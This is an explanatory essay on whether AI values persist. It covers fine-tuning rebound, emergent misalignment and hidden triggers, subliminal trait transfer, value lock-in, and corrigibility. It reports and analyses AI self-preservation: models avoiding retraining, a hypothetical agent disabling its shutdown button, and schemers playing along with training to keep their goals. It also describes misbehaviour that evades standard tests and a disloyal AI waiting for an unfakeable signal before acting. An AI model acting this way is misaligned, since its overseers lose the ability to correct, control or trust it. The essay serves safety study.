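Researchers ran two kinds of experiment. To test whether models resist fine-tuning, they fine-tuned a model on three equal parts of a dataset in turn and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward training), and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward training). Backward training gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the error was 0.1589 backward and 0.2018 forward.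 Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. Training error also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a low error doesn't prove that the model was returning to a naturally stable state.

The other experiment tested for what they call rebound. They fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples did better at first, but their performance fell faster when they were then trained on a small number of unsafe or negative ones. The decline then slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining.

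If models return to their earlier behaviour after a disturbance, as a spring returns to its resting length, this repair protects what they learned in pretraining and undoes the values their makers added afterwards. Ji and colleagues trained models on unsafe answers, which would push a model towards unsafe behaviour even if it had no tendency to return. Earlier studies they cite provide better evidence, because fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. But that fine-tuning still changed the models' weights. No one has shown that a model reverts by itself while its weights are fixed, and it's hard to see how it could.

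Ji and colleagues' models with the most good training ended up behaving worse than those with less. This doesn't fit the toy model of drift, in which a value that starts further from its resting point than another stays further away throughout its return. A pull towards pretraining could make the behaviour of the models with the most good training decline faster, but something else must have made it end up worse.

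*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory to identify which new training examples make a model less safe. It singles out those whose answers differ most from the ones the safe model would have given. If this is right, developers who keep retraining a model could preserve more of its safety by choosing examples carefully, which would be a form of enforcement.

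### Broad change from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, and would praise Nazis, lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

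The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced it by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, which raised the share of the model's test answers that counted as misaligned from 0% to 40.7%.

This change was imposed from outside, and the model had no chance to refuse it. It resembles slipping Gandhi a pill that is supposed to affect only his driving but also changes his character. Carlsmith's brick-stacking altruist faced the same problem. The result is evidence against the idea that ordinary learning leaves values unchanged, at least in networks that store skills and values in the same weights. The change came from one short course of training, so it isn't slow drift.

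It is less clear whether the model acquired a new final goal. The bad answers don't serve any single aim. Dubiński and colleagues mention one interpretation, that the training gives the model a generally malicious persona, which behaves badly in many kinds of situations. But the same weights can produce quite different personas in response to small cues, and an agent with one fixed goal would not behave that way.

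Some of the original model also survives fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varies considerably between questions, and that they could partly predict it from the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning. They also tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but found no strong example.

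In the Llama experiment, researchers reversed part of the change by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. They took a pattern associated with honesty from the original, well-behaved model and added it to the damaged one, so the repair required both outside intervention and access to the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. On a separate test of honesty, both methods raised the damaged model's score above the original's.

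A more natural way for developers to try to fix a damaged model is to train it on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that this can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models then behaved well on the standard questions, but misbehaved again when the researchers asked for the answers in the form of Python code.

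Mixing the good and bad examples had a similar result. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for Python formatting, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the mixture, and 25.0% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, these figures were 31.2% and 43.3%.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which every fish recipe contained poison and all the others were safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the set, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry.

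A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to behave badly in general. This also stopped the misbehaviour on standard tests, but statements similar to the one used in training could trigger it later, even when they had the opposite meaning.

In these experiments, the trait that persists is the bad one. Later training taught the model not to show it in familiar situations but left much of it in the weights, where it stayed through inertia because nothing acted on it. There is no sign that the model was hiding the trait to protect it. But an inspector who relied on the standard questions would have passed the model, so policing of this kind can fail even if nobody is trying to evade it. The retraining still had some value, since Dubiński and colleagues report that such remedies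 often also reduce misbehaviour when the cues are present.

### Traits passed from one model to another

A model's traits can also spread to other models. In the 2025 experiments that introduced subliminal learning, researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it loved cats. They then had it continue lists of random numbers and removed any output containing anything else. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists, the student sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

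According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), telling a teacher model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a certain pattern to its internal activity. The pattern slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student model trained to pick the same numbers acquires a similar pattern, so it takes on the trait much as if someone had added the pattern to its activity directly.

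The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to a fine-tuning method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a limited correction to add to them. The effect was strongest when the correction was moderately complex, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also found the effect only with limited corrections, but treats that limit as part of how the trait spreads rather than a quirk of the method.

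It also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained copies of a Qwen model as students of a wolf-loving teacher under one prompt and tested them under others. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves for corrections of medium complexity. The percentage was 8.9% without any training.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's usual prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
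|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| No prompt | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

One student model talks about wolves in 95.7% of its answers when the prompt calls it ChatGPT, but almost never when the prompt calls it Qwen. The model has learned to act as if it values wolves in one setting, and it would be odd to say on that basis that it does value them.

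In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, and each later student on numbers from the one before. Every student began as a fresh copy of the same original model. The owl-trained teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first generation of students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers.

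After the first step, the trait lost about 10% of its remaining strength in each generation. Nothing corrected the loss, because no one compared the students with the teacher. Each new student also started from a model with no preference for owls, which pushed the trait back towards zero. Copying the teacher's weights directly would have preserved the preference exactly over any number of generations.

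The figures may overstate how well the trait persists, because the team chose two of its three teachers for producing many usable number lists. Some other teachers produced almost none, and the trait died out in a line that started from one of them.

They also measured the students' internal activity and found that, as with the poisoned recipes, a trait can stay in the weights without showing up in tests of behaviour. Without the usual system prompt, tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. When the team added a tenth-generation student's pattern to the original model, that model began to mention owls, even without the prompt.

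Other studies found that the copying is inexact. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with one favourite colour could make its student more likely to name a different, related colour. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to reproduce an arbitrary mathematical rule. The teacher's outputs accounted for 92% of the variation in the right answers, and the student's outputs accounted for 38%. The paper adds that a liking for owls passes between models built on the same original model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can sometimes pass between different models if the training questions cover a wide range of subjects.

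None of this establishes that a final goal has passed from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that earlier studies used teachers that liked owls or cats, so their results don't show whether the student acquired the liking or only the concept of the animal. A teacher that hated owls would help to settle this. If its student also named owls as its favourite animal, only the concept would have been passed on.

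### Models that examine their own preferences

The researchers in these training experiments did not ask the models whether they wanted to change. A model can protect itself from a change only if it knows about the change and can do something about it. Researchers have found that some language models do act to avoid having their values retrained.

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure something related in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They worried about a side effect of making models better at long tasks. A good problem-solver has to notice when its approach isn't working and reconsider it. A model that learns to do this in general might one day reconsider its goals too, and drop any that don't withstand scrutiny.

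One experiment compared how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, solved quadratic equations when they started with a method that wouldn't work. Just before GPT-4 changed its method, it became more likely to say, when interrupted, that changing was a good idea. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern, so its changes of method seemed to have little to do with its judgement.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the models which of two cards they would prefer in the card game *Dominion*, for every pair in a set of six. The researchers were looking for circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller who drives in circles between three cities. GPT-4 had far fewer than GPT-3.5. When the researchers pointed out a circle and asked whether the model wanted to remove it, GPT-4 answered yes every time, however they phrased the question, while GPT-3.5 sometimes chose to keep it.

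The evidence is only GPT-4's statements that it would change its preferences, and preferences about cards are instrumental, since the point of good cards is to win. But its answers suggest a willingness to repair inconsistencies. Lucassen and colleagues weren't sure whether this was reassuring. More capable models might be settling into preferences that are both stable and open to correction, or they might be on the way to resisting correction.

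Making preferences consistent is also different from preserving them. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle, but the choice of which to reverse determines whether the model's favourite is A, B or C. Its preferences may be more stable afterwards, but consistency alone doesn't determine which of the original ones it keeps.

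## Lock-in of values by early design

If an agent keeps its values for a very long time, whoever chose those values may have a great deal of influence over the future. The argument runs:

1. Early designers decide an advanced agent's final goals.
2. The agent keeps those goals.
3. The agent keeps enough power to act on them.
4. So the designers' choice shapes the long-run future.

Inertia, self-protection, repair and policing all bear on the second step. None of them establishes the first or the third.

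In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the long-run future locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes are at all likely afterwards. Human extinction would be one example. Another is global value lock-in, an event after which every powerful actor holds values from a much narrower range than before and will almost certainly stay within that range.

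The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilization are almost impossible to change. That definition fits poorly if the world is run by an agent like Gandhi, who could take the pill but won't, because its values would in one sense be easy to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only what is likely to happen. They acknowledge that their definition doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his current opinions from a society that has thought for so long that it probably won't change its mind.

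### Keeping values and losing influence

The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century. They kept the rule, and now only a handful remain. An institution can also last while its values change. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, but some of its present economic policies would have got officials purged under Mao.

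An agent could keep its goals perfectly and still lose its power to a rival. If the chance of this is 0.1% each year, the agent has a 37% chance of holding on to power for a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of holding on for ten thousand. Error correction and a strong wish to keep its goals don't improve these odds unless they also help it defeat rivals.

History gives little reason to expect anyone to rule for that long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. Finnveden and colleagues list invasion among the usual causes of instability, along with the deaths of leaders, new technology and revolt. They cite conflicting views on how much leaders' deaths matter. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg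 suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

They argue that this record is weak evidence about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). A government run by such AI wouldn't need soldiers who might change sides, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

### An institution built to last

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly considers an institution that works hard to stay the same. Suppose a world government wants to preserve democracy for a million years. Its founders train an AI to understand what they mean by democracy, discuss many awkward cases with it, and store copies in many places. The institution can later start up a copy, explain a problem raised by a technology the founders never imagined, and ask what they would have thought, which it couldn't learn from a written constitution.

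The restarted judge has had no chance to drift, but it may have to learn a lot before it can rule. A judge from 1850 who had to decide who owns a frozen embryo would first need to learn some biology, and whoever taught him could slant the lesson. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting several copies, presenting the evidence to them in different orders and letting them discuss the result. Some copies could also advise on how to brief the others. If the order of the evidence changes the verdict, or if a fresh copy rejects a fair summary of what an experienced copy wants, the institution has reason to suspect drift.

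Other AIs would do most of the work. An AI that does short tasks can restart from a well-tested state each time, but an AI researcher that needs years of experience can't, so less experienced copies would supervise it. They may not be able to judge all its ideas, but they can refuse to approve a dangerous one. Many AIs would make important decisions by majority vote.

The institution would also test its AIs in simulated emergencies. A disloyal AI might behave well until it saw a signal that testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. To guard against this, the institution could supervise any AI that receives such an unprecedented input and inspect its AIs' internal computations for signs that they are looking for one. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote a lot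 of resources to this could eventually build AIs it could inspect well enough.

In this plan, inertia preserves the stored originals for at most a short time between repairs. The institution repairs its AIs by restarting them from those originals and polices them by supervising them. If it stopped doing both, the AIs might still keep their values, but the plan gives no reason to expect it.

Some arguments might reliably change the mind of any AI that heard them. An institution that feared this could train simple AIs to recognize these arguments and keep them from reaching anyone else. It could also forbid philosophy altogether, or stop all technological progress so that no new questions arose. These measures could preserve a value system that would collapse under examination. But a civilization that stopped technological progress too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the ageing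 Sun made it uninhabitable.

Finnveden and colleagues also warn that resetting and testing minds in this way would be seriously wrong if done to people, and might be wrong if done to AIs. They discuss it partly because unscrupulous rulers might do it anyway.

### Holding on to power

To keep its position, this institution has to start with military and economic dominance that nobody can challenge. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could then prevent any rival from arising. Short of replacing the population, the most extreme version they consider has a loyal AI watching each person all the time.

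They estimate the cost from 2022 prices, when about $10 an hour rented enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year costs $87,600, and watching eight billion people costs about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's economic output in 2022. They note that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion in twenty years. AGI might also make the world much richer. The plan was therefore impossible when they wrote, but it might become affordable within a few decades if the historical trend continued. They say that is uncertain because present hardware is approaching physical limits.

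They doubt that the institution would need to watch people this closely. It would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for unoccupied parts of space. If its own AIs were truly loyal, it could probably let people say what they liked.

Natural disasters threaten an AI civilization less than they threaten humanity. Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. However, the worst asteroids and volcanoes would do most of their damage by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which AIs running on nuclear power wouldn't need. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilization to survive for at least millions of years, and think the main threat after that would be aliens.

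They are fairly confident that an institution could store its values accurately and fend off rivals. They are less sure that its AIs would keep wanting to act on those values, and say they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could achieve that by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that stability could last a trillion years. These estimates are about whether people *could* build such an institution, and give little indication of whether anyone will.

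### Stability by default

Finnveden and colleagues don't think all this effort would necessarily be needed. The world's values might settle down by default if four things were true together:

- Civilization has already invented every major technology, so no new ones disturb it.
- People no longer die of old age, so new generations don't keep replacing old ones.
- Anyone can cheaply give an AI any goal and rely on it to keep that goal.
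- AIs are equally good at gaining resources and defending themselves whatever their final goals are.

The third condition assumes most of what the inertia claim is meant to establish. If an AI's goals were stored separately from everything it learned, and it had no wish to change them, the system of resets would add little protection against drift in those goals. The institution would still matter for keeping power.

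The fourth condition is that competition does not favour some goals over others. It may hold for patient agents that want to use their resources later, but not for agents that refuse to break the law while their rivals do. A dominant institution could make this condition less important by preventing competition, but that would bring back a good deal of enforcement. Default stability in the world therefore requires much more than default stability in each agent.

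There is also a general argument that lock-in will happen eventually. If a civilization has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, and never leaves one, it will almost certainly end up in one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after a thousand years and more than 99.99% after ten thousand. This is a reason to expect that something will become permanent, but not that it will be the first designers' values, since the civilization's values may have changed many times before then.

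### From ten years to forever

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people's actions now could make a predictable difference in the very long run in ways other than preventing extinction. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities differ, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AIs taking power from people.

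He uses "path-dependence" to mean that the outcome depends on events that could easily have gone another way. He prefers the term to "lock-in" because a society might keep changing after passing a point that affects where it ends up. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, its system of government might later change a great deal, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had won.

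Some of his mechanisms again rely on enforcement. A dominant power could have AIs enforce a constitution and restart the original AI to check the others. He compares restarting it to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution. He also describes ways for values to last with much less policing. Most future minds will probably be AIs, and their designers will choose what those AIs want. A dictator who designs his subjects to love him doesn't need to spy on them. A democracy with kinder motives might similarly ensure that each new generation agrees with the moral views of the time, and so lose one of the ways those views have improved.

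People might also use technology to make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might face social pressure to do the same with their moral views. Self-modification is usually treated as a threat to stable values, but here it would preserve them. MacAskill notes that the choice is especially hard to undo if a person also gives himself a desire to keep the new preference.

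He also doesn't think lasting power requires a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely. Many groups with different values could then keep their shares without suppressing one another.

His "lock-in escape velocity" is an answer to people who think no early ruler could control events for millions of years. A government might be able to secure its power for only ten years, but it could use those years to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, use those twenty to secure another forty, and so on.

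Whether this works depends on how fast the risks shrink. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, and 2.5% in the forty after that, with the risk continuing to halve as the periods double in length. Then it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. But if the risk stays at 10% in each period, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, or about ten thousand years, and it will eventually fall. So the risk has to fall from each period to the next, even though each period is twice as long as the last.

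Some people who take lock-in seriously have also had doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky listed it among the weakest points of his "most important century" series, which argued that this century could settle the long-run future. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail but left the question of drift open. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response to the series that contains MacAskill's essay, finds his arguments surprisingly robust but suspects that many of the proposed interventions would not have the intended effect, or any effect. This worry is fair, because an early choice can matter enormously even when no one can tell which option is better.

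A lasting goal may also leave the future open. Suppose every powerful AI permanently wants to give people whatever they want. After fifty years of living with such AIs, people may want different things, partly because of how the AIs have treated them. The AIs' goal would be the same, but it could lead to almost any outcome. MacAskill allows for values that include rules for how they should change, and in that case the rules would last even as the other values changed.

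### Code as evidence

The lock-in inference also assumes that what the designers put into the agent will last. In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI for which this would be false. He wrote that code would have "no privileged status". If programmers wrote a craving for ice cream into the source code, a mature AI would treat it like a typed message saying that it ought to crave ice cream, and the code would give it no more reason to eat ice cream than the message did.

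He called the most advanced form of this design "causal validity semantics". The AI treats its goals as the end of a chain of causes that began with what its programmers intended, and it looks for places where the chain broke. He compares this to typing "friendly" and finding a "q" after the first two letters. You delete the "q" because you know what you meant to type. The AI should correct a bug, a flipped bit or a mistake in its programmers' reasoning in the same way.

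He applied this to the design itself. If the programmers told the AI that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, it would ideally agree and rewrite itself. *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, a post on the SL4 mailing list, illustrates the idea with an AI named Aileen. The programmer reminds her of earlier designs that horrified their makers but left the AI unable to understand what was missing, and explains that such horror is a fallible sign that the makers did not build what they intended.

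Programmers have less control over an AI that can correct their mistakes. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, if a goal system can correct wrong instrumental goals by learning more, a programmer can't set those goals directly. For example, if a programmer told such an AI that exercise makes people ill, it would stop recommending exercise only until it checked the claim and found it false.

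If all this worked, replacing one team of programmers with another should make little difference. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to base its morality on what people have in common. He imagined overlaying everyone's preferences. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would add up. Seven years later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still insisted that well-meaning makers do not put their personal values directly into a friendly AI.

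The makers would still face a major choice in selecting the method. Yudkowsky, for example, would have a majority of humanity settle the most basic questions of fairness. A different team might give more weight to minorities, or count animals. The AI might later revise the method, but it would have to judge the revision by standards it already had.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Ghosts in the Machine* explains why an AI can't avoid depending on the code its programmers wrote. The chess computer Deep Blue made better moves than its programmers could have made, but it did so because of their code. Likewise, an AI treats its code as mere evidence only if that code makes it do so. In the 2001 study, Yudkowsky conceded that if someone deleted the AI's entire friendly philosophy, the fact that its programmers had wanted it to be friendly wouldn't bring the philosophy back. The best he hoped for was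 that the system would shut down in an orderly way.

### What training fixes

Today's developers train a model and hope that it acquires the goals they had in mind, rather than writing those goals in code. In criticizing design guidelines from Yudkowsky's institute, *SIAI critique* objects that reasoning has to grow out of learning, and uses causal validity semantics as its example. An AI that learns its values from rewards may learn to want whatever the rewards encouraged. It would need some further reason to care what the people giving the rewards had intended.

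Under the crystallization hypothesis, which Carlsmith discusses, a trained model's goals may become fixed when it starts behaving as training rewards in order to protect them. If that is right, the goals that last are the ones the model happened to have at that moment. A quirk in training might have given it a preference for paperclips a few weeks earlier, and the designers' careful account of good values would have come too late to replace it.

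*Scheming AIs* also considers a looser version, which requires only that enough of the goal survive to make playing along worthwhile. Suppose the paperclip agent expects 10 clips if it reveals its goal and its makers retrain it. If it plays along, its goal will probably become distorted, so it expects 300 clips instead of 1,000, but that is still far more than 10 and a good reason to play along. The goal that eventually lasts would then be a distorted version of one that arose by accident, and neither the designers nor the early model would have chosen it.

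This makes the first step of the lock-in argument doubtful for trained models. Early design could still shape the future through the choice of training data, the order of training and the point at which the model learns that it is in training. But developers would not have much control over the outcome, so it would be misleading to say that their values had been preserved.

### When mistakes persist

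The better an agent is at keeping its values, the longer it keeps any mistakes in them. Suppose its makers have a 70% chance of giving it good values. If its values never change, there is a 30% chance that it will have bad values forever.

Now suppose people can change the agent's values. Each year they have a 10% chance of correcting bad values and a 1% chance of spoiling good ones. The chance that the values are good rises to about 90% after thirty years and levels off at 91%. The makers could do well by allowing correction for a few decades before making the values permanent. But if the yearly chance of spoiling good values is 5%, the chance that the values are good settles at 67%, and the makers would have done slightly better to leave the agent alone. So the case for allowing correction depends on who makes the corrections and how well they recognize mistakes.

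Treating code as evidence seems to make an agent automatically open to correction. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that one of its goals is a mistake. Its makers would call the goal a mistake 90% of the time if it was one, and 1% of the time if it wasn't. When they do, the agent's estimate rises to about 83%, and it accepts the correction.

But suppose the agent has studied its makers for years and thinks there is only 1 chance in 10,000 that it has misunderstood what they want. The same message raises that probability to only 0.9%, so the agent concludes that they probably misspoke and carries on. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that listens to people only as a source of information has no reason to listen once it thinks it has the information. If it overestimates how well it understands them, this is when they most need to be able to correct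 it.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to make an agent cooperate with correction even when its goals are wrong. In their account, a corrigible agent lets its makers change it or shut it down, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also keeps safety measures working, or at least reports faults, and ensures that any new agents it builds are correctable too.

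They concentrated on getting an agent to accept a shutdown button. Suppose the clip-maker expects to make 1,000 clips if it keeps running and none if its makers press the button, and there is a 10% chance that they will. It would give up almost 100 clips to disable the button. Its makers could try making shutdown worth 2,000 clips to it, but then it would want to be shut down, and might frighten them into pressing the button.

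The obvious compromise, called utility indifference, is to make shutdown worth exactly 1,000 clips, so that the agent gains nothing from causing or preventing it. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. It won't fix a loose wire if the repair means making one fewer clip, and it will leave the button out of a successor for the same reason. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they examined had all the properties they wanted. *Corrigibility Transformation* is a later attempt at the problem that uses designated channels for updates.

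Corrigibility therefore needs to persist as much as any other value does. An agent that accepts correction today but builds successors that don't has only postponed the problem. Its makers want to be able to change all its other values, and they want its willingness to accept those changes to last.

### Openness to correction in developers' documents

AI companies now publish accounts of how they want their models to behave, including how the models should respond to correction. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee, retrain or shut down AI systems. For now, Anthropic ranks this above Claude's broader ethical judgement. Claude may say that it disagrees, and may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it shouldn't resist by lying, sabotage or escape. Anthropic's reason is that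 training is unreliable, so a model could have bad values without knowing it.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to adopt additional goals of their own, such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown. This is meant to keep out self-protection, whereas Anthropic's document is also meant to instill a commitment to oversight.

Anthropic hopes Claude will agree with the reasons for accepting correction, but doesn't want its acceptance to depend on that agreement. In 2001, Yudkowsky would have called this second part a hack, since he wanted the AI to consent to its safeguards. Anthropic's answer is that a model with bad values might withhold its consent because of them. Both could be right, since a safeguard that doesn't need the model's agreement may be the best available protection against a flawed model now, but may still fail if a later model becomes able to rewrite itself.

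These documents show that neither company is trying to fix its models' values permanently at the start. But they describe only what the companies want. The models may not have the intended values, and researchers have already seen some models act to avoid retraining.

Openness to correction also moves some power over the future from the early designers to whoever can make corrections later. That could be a more thoughtful version of the same company, a thief who has stolen the model, or MacAskill's dictator, who would find a fully obedient AI extremely useful. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few it approves of, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. The institution would need to keep those routes open for as long as it lasted and guard against people using one to close the others.
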